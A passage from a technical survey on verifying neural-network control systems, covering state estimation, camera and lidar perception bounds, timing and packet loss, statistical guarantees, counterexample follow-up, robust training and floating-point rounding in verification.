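In the example, the action u cancels out of the error because the estimator knows u and the sensor is equally accurate everywhere. Sensor accuracy varies in one test case from *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026), where a car finds its position from a beacon and the noise grows with distance. If the car drives away from the beacon, its later estimates get worse, so the error depends on past actions and no single ε describes it well.

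Paudel and Borquez identify two ways a safe set computed for the exact state can fail when applied to an estimate. The true state may already be unsafe when the estimate reaches the edge of the safe set. The estimation error also changes over time, so a margin that covers it now may be too small later. They therefore add the estimate and its uncertainty to the state, enlarge the unsafe set by the current uncertainty, and let an adversary choose the unexpected part of each reading within limits that depend on that uncertainty. In simulations, this method nearly eliminated the collisions that occurred when the safety controller treated the estimate as exact. It was also less cautious than fixed safety margins that prevented collisions equally well.

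The extra variables make the computation much larger. With 12 uncertain state variables, describing their uncertainty alone takes 78 numbers. Paudel and Borquez train a neural network to approximate the safe set, so a strict proof would also have to bound that network's error. Their probability applies to each instant separately. If the chance of an unsafe state is at most 1% at each of 50 instants, the chance of at least one unsafe state during the run could be as high as 50%.

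### Cameras and lidar

Setting a separate error bound on each pixel is a poor way to describe the errors in a camera image. If the camera moves slightly, a pixel at the edge of an object can change from black to white, which is too large a change for a small per-pixel bound ε to cover. At dusk, all pixels get darker together, perhaps by 20% of the brightness range. A bound of 20% per pixel covers dusk, but it also allows an obstacle to get lighter while the road around it gets darker. If their brightness differs by less than 40% of the range, the obstacle can vanish, and no controller could pass verification.

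One alternative replaces the camera with a generative image model, a neural network that draws an image from the plant's state and a few extra numbers called latents. The verifier joins this model to the policy and searches over the latents instead of the pixels. Most earlier work used generative adversarial networks (GANs), whose latents have no direct physical meaning. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) trains a model whose latents are physical quantities, such as lighting, so an engineer can state which conditions a proof covers.

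The main test is a car that must stop before a stationary obstacle. A perception network estimates the distance from a 32 × 32 pixel image 20 times a second, and a second network controls the brakes. The starting states, with distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, are divided into 10,000 cells. With an existing grayscale GAN simulating the camera, the new procedure proved 6,536 cells safe and found failures in the other 3,464. An earlier method had left 3,868 cells undecided. The work took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, nearly all of it on those 3,868 cells.

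Most of the 3,464 failures are due to the simulated car's braking limit rather than the networks. With full braking, the car slows by 7.9 metres per second squared, so it needs v²/15.9 metres to stop from speed v. A collision is therefore unavoidable from about 32% of the start states.

For colour images, the existing GAN produced a problem too large for the processor's memory. The new image model has 29,000 parameters instead of 3.86 million and reproduced unseen images better. With it, the procedure decided over 80% of the cells in 550 hours, and nearly all of the undecided cells had yet to be analysed. This result uses a simpler perception network than the original benchmark. Of the perception networks that Akinwande and colleagues compared, the most accurate had less than half the distance error of the others but was the slowest to verify. Verification proved 10 cells in about ten hours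 for this network, compared with 120 cells for the simplest.

The model allows the lighting to change freely at every step, so the proofs are stronger than necessary, but a reported failure could depend on lights that flicker 20 times a second. Akinwande and colleagues state that their guarantees hold for the system with the image model, and that there is no formal guarantee that the model matches the camera. Their images come from a simulator. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) describes a related method that is so far limited to fairly low-resolution grayscale images.

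A second approach skips the image and bounds the error of what the perception network reports. Geng and colleagues treat the camera and perception network together as one noisy sensor,

y = g(x) + v,

where g(x) is the quantity that the controller needs, such as the car's position, and v is the perception error. Conformal prediction bounds v, and ordinary reachability analysis does the rest. The verifier never has to analyse the perception network, so its size doesn't matter. The drawback is that the bound applies only to conditions like those in the recorded runs.

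Perception errors depend on where the system is, so Geng and colleagues divide the states into regions and bound the errors separately in each. They tested this on Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to swing back and forth to climb a hill. A perception network estimated the car's position from blurred images. They used 500 simulated runs to choose the regions, 1,500 to calculate the bounds and 2,000 to test them. With seven regions and a target of 95%, the errors stayed within their bounds in 95.2% of the test runs. The widths of the reachable sets added up to 4.36 over 90 steps, compared with 5.51 for the best earlier method, whose bounds varied with time rather than by region. The proof took 256 hours instead of 48, because a reachable set that overlaps several regions must be analysed once for each. With only two regions, the total width was over 9, so dividing the states helps only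 if the division is fine enough.

The second test used lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Small movements can change a lidar scan drastically, and pulses that bounce off a surface can return false distances. A hand-written rule, instead of a neural policy, steered a simulated racing car at a tenth of full size. The perception network processed 21 distances and passed its output to an estimator. At the 95% level, the analysis showed that the car stays about 21 centimetres from the walls for five seconds. The time-based bounds gave 20 centimetres, so the gain from regions was small.

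### Sampling, delay and lost packets

Timing can change a verdict even when every reading is exact. In the single pendulum benchmark of ARCH-COMP 2026, the pendulum starts between 1.0 and 1.175 radians from upright, and the controller must keep it within 1.0 radian from 0.5 to 1 second after the start. The controller computes a torque every 0.05 seconds and holds it until the next update. Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved the requirement, in 0.6 to 4.1 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, let the same network change the torque continuously and found a violation. From the highest starting angle and speed, the pendulum was still outside the limit after half a second.

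Both verdicts can be correct, because they concern different systems. The sampled policy holds each push slightly longer as the pendulum swings back, which may be why it arrives in time. An engineer should therefore verify the loop with the deployed software's timing. However, *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that real systems run neither continuously nor at a fixed frequency, because small errors make the interval fluctuate. A proof that assumes intervals of exactly 0.05 seconds therefore doesn't cover an interval of 0.06 seconds.

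Some controllers vary the interval deliberately to save communication. Ma, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)*, keep the last action until the state has moved far enough from the last one sent. In simplified form, with the target at zero, the sensor sends a new reading when

|x − x_sent|² > a|x|² + b|x_sent|².

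With a = 0 and b = 0.04, the basic rule sends an update whenever the state has changed by more than 20% of its last transmitted value. The full rule adds a reserve that builds up while changes are small and lets later changes briefly exceed the threshold. A second version calculates the next sending time in advance, so nothing has to monitor the state in between. For both versions, Ma and colleagues derive conditions that guarantee stability and a certified region of attraction, and they choose the sending rule to make that region large. They demonstrate the method on a simulated inverted pendulum.

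The analysis assumes exact measurements of the full state. With noisy readings, the simplified rule would make the sensor send mostly noise near the target, because the threshold shrinks towards zero there while the noise does not.

Delay is harder to tolerate than irregular sampling. If the readings in the earlier example arrive one step late, the loop without noise becomes

next x = 1.1x − k · (previous x).

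For k = 2.0, the oscillation now grows by about 41% per step, so the loop is unstable even with perfect sensors. The k = 0.6 loop remains stable, but the largest deviation that noise can sustain rises from 1.2ε to about 2.6ε. With a delay of two steps, the k = 0.6 loop is unstable too. The largest delay for which stability can be shown is a standard quantity in control theory, and *Data-driven control of network systems* (2025) describes finding it as the primary challenge in analyzing delayed systems.

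A verifier can handle a fixed delay by storing the readings still in transit as extra state variables. With a two-step delay, the 12-variable quadrotor from ARCH-COMP would have 36 variables. A simpler method treats the delay as measurement error, since a reading τ seconds old is wrong by at most τ times the quantity's maximum rate of change. For the emergency-braking car at 30 metres per second, an image that arrives one frame late adds 1.5 metres of error, about four times the mean distance error of the simplest perception network.

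When a packet is lost, the actuator needs a rule for what to do. In the model in *Safety Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Networked Systems under Communication Constraints* (2025), it repeats the previous action. Suppose the k = 0.6 loop starts at x = 1 and the first action, −0.6, arrives and brings x to 0.5. If the next packet is lost, the repeated action brings x to −0.05, which is harmless. If the next three packets are all lost, x reaches −1.32, farther from the target than at the start. With no action during those three steps, x would have grown only to 0.67.

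The proof therefore needs a limit on consecutive losses, just as it needs ε. If 1% of packets are lost independently at ten packets a second, three losses in a row occur about once a day. Real losses often come in bursts, so such runs could be much more frequent. Lost actions also disturb the estimator. In the model above, the controller predicts the state as if every action arrived. After a loss, the prediction uses an action that the plant never received, so u no longer cancels out of the estimation error.

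The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) concludes that random delays, jitter and packet loss should not be treated as negligible. Some conventional controllers have stronger results. *A Robust Model Predictive Control Method for Networked Control Systems* (Beger, 2025) extends a controller that plans ahead using a plant model, so that it keeps its original properties under bounded delays and dropouts. A policy that outputs one action at a time has no planned sequence to fall back on, although an engineer could train it to produce one.

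### What a confidence level promises

A worst-case proof shows that no failure can occur under its assumptions, however unlikely, while a statistical guarantee allows a stated share of runs to fail. Geng and colleagues combine the two. They allow the perception error to exceed its bound in 5% of runs and prove that the plant stays inside the reachable set in all the others.

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, verify the whole control loop statistically. They simulate runs with random start states and disturbances, and reject the policy if any run breaks a safety limit or falls short of a minimum performance. The failed runs then become training cases. If every run succeeds, they can conclude with 99% confidence that the probability of a failed run is at most 1%. The simplest version of such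 a test needs 459 successful runs to reach this conclusion, because 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 1%. This number does not depend on the size of the network or plant.

After each success, Curcio and colleagues enlarge the set of start states and train again. The final regions had 6.14 times the volume of a mathematically certified region for a cart-pole and 224 times for a quadrotor. The quadrotor's ratio is larger mainly because it has 12 state variables instead of four. In both cases, the final region is on average about 57% longer in each direction. The certified regions belong to a linear controller and a linear plant model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing proof with sampling.

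They then tested the policies on hardware, including in wind from a large fan. The version trained with noisy observations and actions was the steadiest on the quadrotor, while the certified linear controller failed in the wind. But quadrotor policies from the first training stage, which had passed the same statistical test on a smaller region, failed to complete a course in a more detailed simulator. The course may have taken them outside that region, or the more detailed physics may have caused the failure. The certificate covers neither case, because its probability applies only to runs drawn from the original simulator and region.

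The choice of random disturbances matters as much as the number of runs. With a limit of 15ε, the k = 2.0 loop would almost certainly pass 459 short runs with independent random errors, but a worst-case analysis rejects it because of errors that alternate in sign. The statistical approval is misleading if something in the system, such as a vibration at the right frequency, can produce such errors. Otherwise, the worst-case rejection is too strict.

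The 99% confidence is a property of the test rather than of any policy that passes it. A policy that fails slightly more than 1% of the time has about a 1% chance of passing by luck. If an engineer tests 50 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is about 39%. Training methods that alternate between testing and repair should therefore either divide the permitted error among all the attempts or run a final test with a stricter limit. Similarly, the 95% in conformal prediction is an average over possible sets of recorded data. With 1,500 recorded runs, the true figure for one particular bound could easily be 94%.

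A bound on the failure probability across all machines does not establish how often a particular machine will fail. If at most 1% of runs fail, every machine could fail once in a hundred runs, or one machine in a hundred could fail every time because its gyroscope has an unusually large bias. In the second case, repeating the run on the same machine does not help. An engineer can distinguish the two cases by drawing many sensor biases and running several tests with each. The chance of failure also grows with operating time. If each ten-second run has an independent 1% chance of failure, an hour of such runs has about a 97% chance of containing at least one failure.

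## When a check fails or gives no answer

When a verifier returns a counterexample, the engineer has to find out what it means for the real system. If the result is "unknown", the engineer first has to get a definite answer. In either case, the engineer could also narrow the claim until it passes, which is sometimes justified but sometimes hides a failure.

### Following up a counterexample

The engineer first replays the counterexample. For a property of the network, this means running the deployed policy on both inputs and comparing the actions. For a property of the closed loop, it means simulating the trajectory from the counterexample's starting state with its measurement errors. If the violation disappears, the usual causes are a tie between two scores, rounding, or a simplification in the verifier's model.

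If the violation is real, further checks can measure it. Lowering the noise bound shows how small an error can cause it, and raising the tolerance shows how far the action can jump. In the wireless controller CMARS, an error of only a tenth of the noise bound caused the jump from 3 to 29 units, so a sensor ten times as accurate would not have prevented it.

The engineer then has to determine whether the state can occur. In a closed-loop counterexample it can, at least within the model, because the run starts from a permitted state. A network counterexample is only a point in the box of inputs being checked, and the system may never reach it. The engineer can rule it out if its readings contradict each other, like the impossible video histories described earlier, or if a backward search finds no earlier state leading to it, provided the plant model is right. Absence from the logs does not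 rule it out, since the state may just be rare.

A constraint that excludes an impossible input should be based on why such readings cannot occur, not just on the one the verifier found. In the two-neuron policy from earlier, the action rises with slope 2 until the reading x reaches 0.5. An error of 0.1 changes the action by 0.2, so a check that limits this change to 0.15 fails, and the verifier might return x = 0.3 as a counterexample. If the engineer excludes readings between 0.29 and 0.31, the verifier will find another counterexample, for example at 0.32, because the check fails at every reading below about 0.52.

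The check fails because the policy's slope is too steep. A slope of 1.5 would meet the limit, but the policy would then reach full action at x = 0.67 instead of 0.5 and respond more weakly to most readings below 0.67. If that response is too weak for the plant, the policy cannot meet the requirement at this noise level, and the engineer needs a better sensor or a looser limit.

If the state in a counterexample can occur and the action is sensible, the property was wrong. If the action is not sensible, the policy needs repair. Zangooei and colleagues note that violations often point to a training deficiency, such as overfitting, which may affect more than the states in the counterexample.

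### Following up an unknown

The best bound reached by the time limit can help the engineer decide whether to allow more time. If the permitted change is 0.25 and the verifier stopped at 0.26, more time will probably be enough. If it stopped at 3.2, as the interval calculation did in the earlier example, the engineer should change the method. When few queries remain, more time is often the easiest remedy. Gurobi left 17 queries undecided on the deeper CMARS policy with 30 allocations, and allowing six hours for each instead of ten minutes would take just over four days at most. A longer search for counterexamples can run in parallel.

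The engineer can next tighten the bounds, for example by optimising the slopes of the linear bounds or by using the conditions on the output. After that, the engineer can split the input range. Everett describes simulation-guided partitioning, which avoids unnecessary splits. The algorithm first runs the network on random inputs and records the range of the outputs. It then computes bounds for each piece of the input range and stops splitting a piece once its bounds lie inside the recorded range, because further splitting there could not shrink the overall bounds.

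In the two-neuron example, the sampled actions lie between 0 and 1. For x between 0 and 0.5, the interval bounds are also 0 to 1, so that piece is finished. For x between 0.5 and 1, the bounds are 0 to 2, so the algorithm cuts this piece in two. The bounds for both halves are 0.5 to 1.5, which halves the overestimate. Splitting also shows which pieces are proved and which are not, which is more useful than a single "unknown" for the whole range.

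If splitting stalls, another engine may succeed, since engines often timed out on different queries in the checks of CMARS and the streaming controller Pensieve. The last resort is to use a smaller network, which left fewer queries unknown for Pensieve. But a smaller network is a new policy, so the engineer has to repeat every check, including those the old policy passed.

### When narrowing the range hides the failure

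Proving a property over a smaller range is legitimate if the claim states the range. The proof hides a failure if the excluded states can occur, the policy will still act in them, and the reader sees only the word "proved". The congestion controller Aurora is a clear example because the range in which its properties hold probably excludes idle connections, which occur constantly in use.

Lowering the noise bound below the sensor's real error or raising the tolerance until the check passes has the same effect. A good test is whether the engineer could have justified the new limits before seeing the counterexample, for example from a physical law or the sensor's data sheet.

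An engineer can also enforce an exclusion by adding a software check that keeps the policy from acting on readings outside the proved range. Something else, such as a fallback controller, then has to act in those cases.

Narrowing the range after an unknown result is less suspicious, because nobody has found a failure in the part left out, but the result can still mislead. Sasaki and colleagues report several such proofs from ARCH-COMP 2026, the competition for closed-loop tools, and the tools' developers labelled them differently. CORA's developers listed the CartPole problem as verified, with an asterisk, although the proof covers only a smaller start set. JuliaReach's developers kept the quadrotor problem as unknown and mentioned only in the text a proof covering 10⁻¹² of the original volume. JuliaReach's labelling is safer because a reader who looks only at the table won't mistake a proof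 for a tiny part of the range for a proof of the requirement.

### Retraining on counterexamples

The most direct repair is to add the counterexamples to the training data, retrain the policy, verify it again, and repeat until the verifier finds nothing. In imitation learning, the engineer can ask the expert for the right action in each new state. Reinforcement learning has no right answers to copy, so the engineer starts training episodes from the failing states or adds a penalty such as

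max(0, |π(x) − π(x + s)| − d)

for each counterexample pair, where d is the tolerance. If the policy picks the action with the highest score, its choice gives no gradient, so the penalty has to act on the scores instead.

This process is not guaranteed to end, because each round changes the policy everywhere, and a fix in one place can create a failure in another. Good test results do not show that it is nearly finished. Training the highway car with frequent emergency braking ended the crashes in testing, but the verifier still found about three quarters as many counterexample regions as before.

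The same process can train a controller together with its Lyapunov function V, the energy-like function that has to fall as the loop runs. Take the plant next x = 1.1x + u with the action u = −kx, and let V = x². The requirement is that V falls by at least 10% per step. With k = 0.05, the state grows by 5% per step, and a verifier could return x = 1 as a counterexample. There the violation is

(1.1 − k)² − 0.9 = 1.1025 − 0.9 = 0.2025.

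Its slope with respect to k is −2.1, so one training step of size 0.1 raises k to 0.26. V now falls by 29% per step at every x. In a real problem, the controller and V are both networks, and the training step adjusts both. Changing V alone may be enough if the controller was already stable and the old V did not prove it. Fixing one state does not guarantee that the others are fixed, so the verifier has to search again.

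Li and colleagues describe two ways to train a controller and its certificate together. One is this process, which they call counterexample-guided synthesis. The other is certified training, which minimises a computed bound on the violation over a whole box instead of the violation at single points. The linear bounds in their verifier, α,β-CROWN, are differentiable, so a training algorithm can use their gradients.

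### Monotonic architectures

If the property is monotonicity, the engineer can choose a network that cannot violate it. If every weight on every path from one input to the output is zero or positive, and every activation function is increasing, then raising that input cannot lower the output. The engineer then doesn't need a verifier for this property, and retraining can't break it as long as the training algorithm keeps those weights nonnegative.

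The constraint makes the network less flexible. With ReLU activations, its output can only curve upwards as the chosen input rises, so it cannot level off. The two-neuron policy climbs and then stays flat, which is monotonic, but it needs a negative weight on its second neuron. Adding a mirrored activation, min(0, z), fixes this, because 1 + min(0, 2x − 1) gives the same action between 0 and 1 with no negative weight on x.

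A policy that picks the highest-scoring of the six bitrates can still switch from a high bitrate to a low one as throughput rises, even if all six scores rise with throughput. The network should instead output one monotonic number, which fixed thresholds convert to a bitrate. Even then, the policy may be very sensitive to noise, because a jump from 3 units to 29 satisfies monotonicity if it goes in the expected direction.

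### Smoothness penalties

A common way to reduce sensitivity is to perturb training inputs at random and penalise the resulting change in the action. This regularisation takes little computation and works with any network, but it does not guarantee that a noise property holds. It limits the average change over the sampled pairs of original and perturbed inputs, and the property must hold even for the worst possible pair.

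Suppose a policy jumps at one value of an input that ranges from 0 to 1, and random errors of up to 0.01 perturb that input. Only one pair in 200, each made of an original input and its perturbed copy, falls on opposite sides of the jump. If the jump exists for just 1% of the combinations of the other inputs, only one pair in 20,000 crosses it, and about 99% of training batches with 256 pairs contain no such pair. The smoothness penalty then barely affects the jump. The penalty is still worth trying before a proof, since a smoother policy usually has tighter bounds, but the retrained policy needs the same checks as any other.

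### From perturbed observations to computed bounds

Researchers began studying reinforcement learning with perturbed observations well before closed-loop verifiers could handle many trained policies. In 2017, Sandy Huang and others showed that small, deliberately chosen changes to the input could make trained policies fail. One defence was to train on such inputs, and a 2018 method by Pattanaik and others used gradients to find bad readings during training. In 2020, Huan Zhang and others used relaxations of the network to estimate the worst reading, and a year later they trained a second network to act as the adversary. Everett's 2021 tutorial includes a method that considers each action's worst outcome among the states that fit the reading. If one action is worth 10 at the measured state but only 2 at another possible state, and a second action is worth at least 7 at every possible state,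 the method picks the second.

Training on bad readings protects only against the readings that the search finds. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, train on the whole set of possible readings instead. Their method extends an actor-critic algorithm, in which a second network, the critic, estimates the future reward of the policy's actions. For each state, it works as follows:

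1. Enclose all readings within the noise bound in a zonotope, the set with shared symbols that closed-loop tools also use.
2. Pass this set through the policy to get a set that contains every possible action.
3. Carry out the action at the centre of the set.
4. Update the weights so that the centre earns a higher reward and the set becomes smaller.

The penalty is proportional to the logarithm of the set's width. Halving the width from 0.2 to 0.1 therefore lowers the penalty by the same amount as halving it from 0.02 to 0.01, so the penalty keeps pushing training towards a less responsive policy even when the set is already narrow. A weighting factor balances the penalty against the reward.

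Wendl and colleagues compared the method with ordinary training and with training on several kinds of bad readings, using small networks and five random seeds. They measured verified performance, the lower bound on reward that CORA proves for every permitted sequence of errors. Set-based training allowed verification with errors up to nine times as large. The policies trained on bad readings did well against the attacks they had trained on, but their verified performance was no better than with ordinary training. None of the competing methods trained on computed bounds, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain is due to this particular way of computing them.

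One variant penalises only the set of actions and took 1.6 to 1.9 times as long to train as the ordinary method. Another also passes the sets through the critic and took 4.2 to 5.3 times as long. The first variant produced more cautious policies. Its quadrotor withstood the largest errors, but it climbed more slowly, reached its target later and had worse verified performance when errors were small. Wendl and colleagues state that their training guarantees nothing by itself, so each policy still needs verification.

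### Orca and Canopy

Canopy applies a similar idea to congestion control. Yang and colleagues first released it in 2024 as C3. The results below are from that release, and figures in the later version may differ. C3 retrains Orca, the controller that left much of a link unused when its delay reading was wrong by up to 5%. Orca can also fail without added noise. On another synthetic trace, the conventional algorithm Cubic suggested a congestion window of more than 100 packets, but Orca repeatedly cut it to less than 50 and stayed in that state.

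Orca's network outputs a number a between −1 and 1, which changes Cubic's window as follows:

new window = 2²ᵃ × Cubic's window.

The network can set the congestion window to between a quarter of and four times Cubic's. The robustness property in C3 requires that an error of up to 5% in the delay change the window by at most 1%, so the network's output, *a*, can move by only about 0.007. A separate performance property forbids increasing the window after a series of long delays or decreasing it after a series of short ones.

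A yes-or-no verdict would be a poor training signal, because an untrained controller nearly always fails. C3 instead computes interval bounds on the change in the window and scores the share of that interval that lies inside the permitted range. If the computed change runs from −3% to 1% and the property permits −1% to 1%, the score is 0.5. The total reward is

(1 − λ) × Orca's usual reward + λ × verifier score,

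with λ = 0.25 in the main experiments. Yang and colleagues call the score a distance, but it is an overlap. For the performance property, it is zero whether the computed range narrowly misses the permitted one or lies far outside it, so the controller gets no credit for coming closer. This cannot happen with the robustness property, because the computed range always includes zero change.

During training, the verifier divides the delay range into five slices and keeps the other readings at their observed values. In the evaluation, Yang and colleagues used 50 slices and ran the controllers on 18 synthetic and four real network traces. The ranges in the table cover different groups of traces and, for the first two rows, different buffer sizes.

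| Property | Measure | Orca | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window must not grow after long delays | Average share of slices proved | 24–44% | 54–69% |
| Window must not shrink after short delays | Average share of slices proved | 14–43% | 67–75% |
| 5% noise changes the window by at most 1% | Share of steps with every slice proved | under 5% | 44–70% |

C3 is much better than Orca on all three measures, but the certificates are partial. Even on the best group of traces, the verifier could not prove robustness at 30% of the steps. Some of those steps may be safe, since interval bounds are loose. The proofs also apply only to readings near those that occurred on the traces.

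Behaviour under noise also improved. With random errors of up to 5%, Orca's use of the available capacity fell by as much as 18%, while that of the C3 controller trained for robustness fell by at most 2%. A second controller, trained for the performance property, had 95th-percentile delays that were 7 to 38% lower than Orca's with small buffers and 29 to 78% lower with large ones. Yang and colleagues trained a separate controller for each property, so no single controller achieved both results.

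The drawbacks were lower throughput in some conditions and slower training. On real traces with large buffers, the performance-trained controller used 7.5% less capacity than Orca. Raising λ from 0.25 to 0.75 cut delays by a further 42% but reduced the use of capacity by 10.1%. Training ran at about a fifth of Orca's speed. The extra signal is needed because ordinary training was moving Orca's controller away from the property. As its usual reward rose, its verifier score fell.

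### The navigation benchmark

ARCH-COMP 2026 includes a direct test of whether such training helps verification. A simulated robot starts near the point (3, 3), and must avoid a square obstacle and be in a goal region around the origin after six seconds. Its policy acts every 0.2 seconds. There are two networks of the same size, one from ordinary reinforcement learning and one from the set-based kind. Sasaki and colleagues report these times in seconds:

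| Tool | Standard controller | Robustly trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 411.6 | 2.3 |
| CROWN-Reach | 134.9 | 22.5 |
| JuliaReach | not proved | 7.6 |

For the standard controller, CORA had to split the start set repeatedly, and CROWN-Reach split it into 640 pieces, compared with 25 for the robust controller. The gain is largest for CORA, whose developers also worked on the training method, but the other tools benefit too. In a similar comparison by Wendl and colleagues, a fourth tool, NNV, verified only the robust controller, in about 32 minutes.

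### Safer or only easier to verify

CORA and CROWN-Reach proved both navigation controllers safe, so on this benchmark robust training changed only the effort needed to verify them. But the benchmark has no measurement noise. When Wendl and colleagues added small errors to the readings in a navigation task, robust training did make the controller safer. They proved the robust controller safe, while the standard controller's trajectories hit the obstacle.

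Training against computed bounds can also make a network easier to verify without changing its actions. For readings between 0 and 1, the networks ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x) and ReLU(x) both output x. Interval bounds give −2 to 3 for the first and 0 to 1 for the second. A penalty on the width of these bounds would favour the second network, although the two are equally safe.

An engineer can separate the two effects, a safer controller and a tighter analysis, by both attacking and verifying each controller. The true worst case lies between the worst result an attack finds and the bound the verifier proves. Suppose attacks reduce the standard controller's reward to 60 and the verifier guarantees only 10, while the figures for the robust controller are 62 and 55. The guarantee has improved by 45 points, but most of that could come from tighter analysis, because the standard controller's true worst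 case may already be close to 60. If attacks reduced the standard controller's reward to 20, the robust one would certainly be safer, because its reward is guaranteed to be at least 55. The C3 measurements also point to a safer controller, since the smaller loss of capacity under noise appeared in actual runs, though with random errors rather than an attack.

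## Whether the proof holds for the deployed system

A proof applies to a mathematical description of the controller and its plant. The running system differs from that description because its processor rounds numbers, its parts wear out and engineers retrain the controller. The verification software can also contain bugs.

### Rounding

Deployed networks compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits (about seven in the common 32-bit format), so most operations introduce a small rounding error. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) points out that nearly all robustness tools assume the network computes with exact real numbers.

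In exact arithmetic, the two-neuron policy from earlier, u = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(2x − 1), satisfies the property that an error of 0.1 changes the action by at most 0.21. Rounding can break this property. Suppose the software computes 2x as (2x + 1,000,000) − 1,000,000. 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so the result is always a multiple of 0.0625. The software computes 2x as 0.0625 instead of 0.09 at x = 0.045, and as 0.3125 instead of 0.29 at x = 0.145. These inputs are 0.1 apart, but the action changes by 0.25, which exceeds the 0.21 limit.

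Trained networks rarely contain such large numbers, but they can fail without them. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on integer programming, to attack two image classifiers. They dimmed each of 64 images until MIPVerify could only just prove that small changes would not alter the classification. They then made tiny random changes within the proven region and ran the network on five standard implementations, two for ordinary processors and three for graphics processors. In 82 of the 320 combinations of image and implementation, they found a changed image that the network classified differently. The fastest convolution method accounted for 32 of these, while matrix multiplication on the same graphics processor accounted for eight.

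Jia and Rinard chose images at the edge of what MIPVerify could prove, so these numbers are not failure rates for normal use. A less precise verifier, CROWN, verified 29 of the 32 original images from one data set but none of the dimmed versions, because its over-approximation left a margin that happened to be larger than the rounding error. That margin is not dependable, since Jia and Rinard also built a network that CROWN wrongly verified.

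Murray examined the same question for an existing, formally verified certifier that uses Lipschitz bounds. For three normally trained networks, a search found false certificates only for input changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. With 16-bit numbers, the range rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009, which is no longer negligible compared with a noise bound of 0.01. At the networks' usual bounds, a search with 32-bit arithmetic found no failures among the test images.

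Murray then added a million to every neuron in one network's last hidden layer and cancelled the addition in the output layer, much as in the example above. The network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000. The search refuted 24 of those certificates. On a similarly altered network for colour images, it refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9% of the total.

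An attacker can also make a network's behaviour depend on the hardware. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, where 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. Szász and colleagues hid such a sum in an image classifier, which then got 98.11% of images right at one precision and 0.11% at the other. All ten verifier configurations they tested missed it. The result of another hidden sum depended on the order of additions, which software libraries choose for speed. On a graphics processor, the network with that sum was 98.11% accurate when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% accurate when it processed one. Engineers often test controllers on large batches of readings and then deploy them on a small processor that handles one reading at a time, so a test could easily miss such a backdoor.

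Rounding is therefore a minor risk for a network that the engineer trained, as long as the proof has some margin, but a serious risk for one from an untrusted supplier.

### Allowing for rounding in the proof

The engineer can calculate a bound E on how far rounding moves each output and include it in the property. For a continuous action, the verifier must then prove a tolerance of d − 2E, because each of the two compared actions can be off by E. For a policy that picks the highest score, every action within 2E of the top score counts as a possible choice. Murray's new certifier works similarly and takes milliseconds per input. It requires activations that computers evaluate exactly, such as ReLU, so it excludes the hyperbolic tangent used in the original Aurora.

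The bound E has to hold across the whole input range because rounding errors vary from one input to the next. E also depends on the precision and the order of operations. Verifying a slightly larger noise bound is not a substitute because, as Jia and Rinard warn, nothing guarantees that the extra margin covers the rounding error.

Verifying the program code itself would avoid the problem, but the tools are not ready. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code in C. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% and a wrong one on 3%, so about one definite answer in five was wrong. The benchmark includes the activation function x/(1 + |x|), which always increases with x in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, raising x from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers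 the result by 0.00000006. A requirement that the output never decrease would fail here if it allowed no tolerance, but any practical tolerance is larger than this drop.

Quantisation replaces floating-point numbers with integers, usually 8-bit ones. Integer addition gives the same result in any order if no number overflows, which removes one of the main reasons machines compute different results. Jia and Rinard describe a related scheme in which all exact results are multiples of a fixed step. If the step is 0.01 and the computing error stays below 0.005, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result.

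Quantising a network changes its weights, so a proof about the original network does not carry over. The engineer has to verify the quantised version, and Cordeiro and colleagues note that integers need a different encoding from the one mainstream verifiers use. Quantising the readings also adds to the measurement error. In the crosswind example, an 8-bit position reading over 8 metres has steps of 3.1 centimetres, which add an error of up to 1.6 centimetres. That error counts three times in the calculation, so it lowers the permitted tolerance from 1.25 to about 1.20.

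### Bugs in the verifier

In the 2023 verification competition, Marabou reported proofs for every problem in one benchmark, and no other tool found a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of the way Marabou used an external solver. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) cites this case to show that comparing tools misses a wrong proof when none of them finds a counterexample.

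They therefore trained 26 networks to misclassify chosen inputs while making those inputs hard to find with the usual searches for counterexamples. This gave them 206 properties that they knew to be false, with violations that were hard to find. Testing verifiers on these properties exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, which are among the most established. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists a version of this test among that year's benchmarks. Before trusting a tool, an engineer can similarly plant a violation in a copy of the controller and check that the tool does not claim to have proved the property.

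The 2026 competition also tightened its rules for counterexamples. Earlier rules let a counterexample violate the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another claimed to refute it with an input just outside the permitted range. Ladner and colleagues explain that the input must now meet the limits exactly. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the result does not count against another tool's proof. Using a fixed version makes the scoring reproducible, but a deployed controller may run on different software and give a different result.

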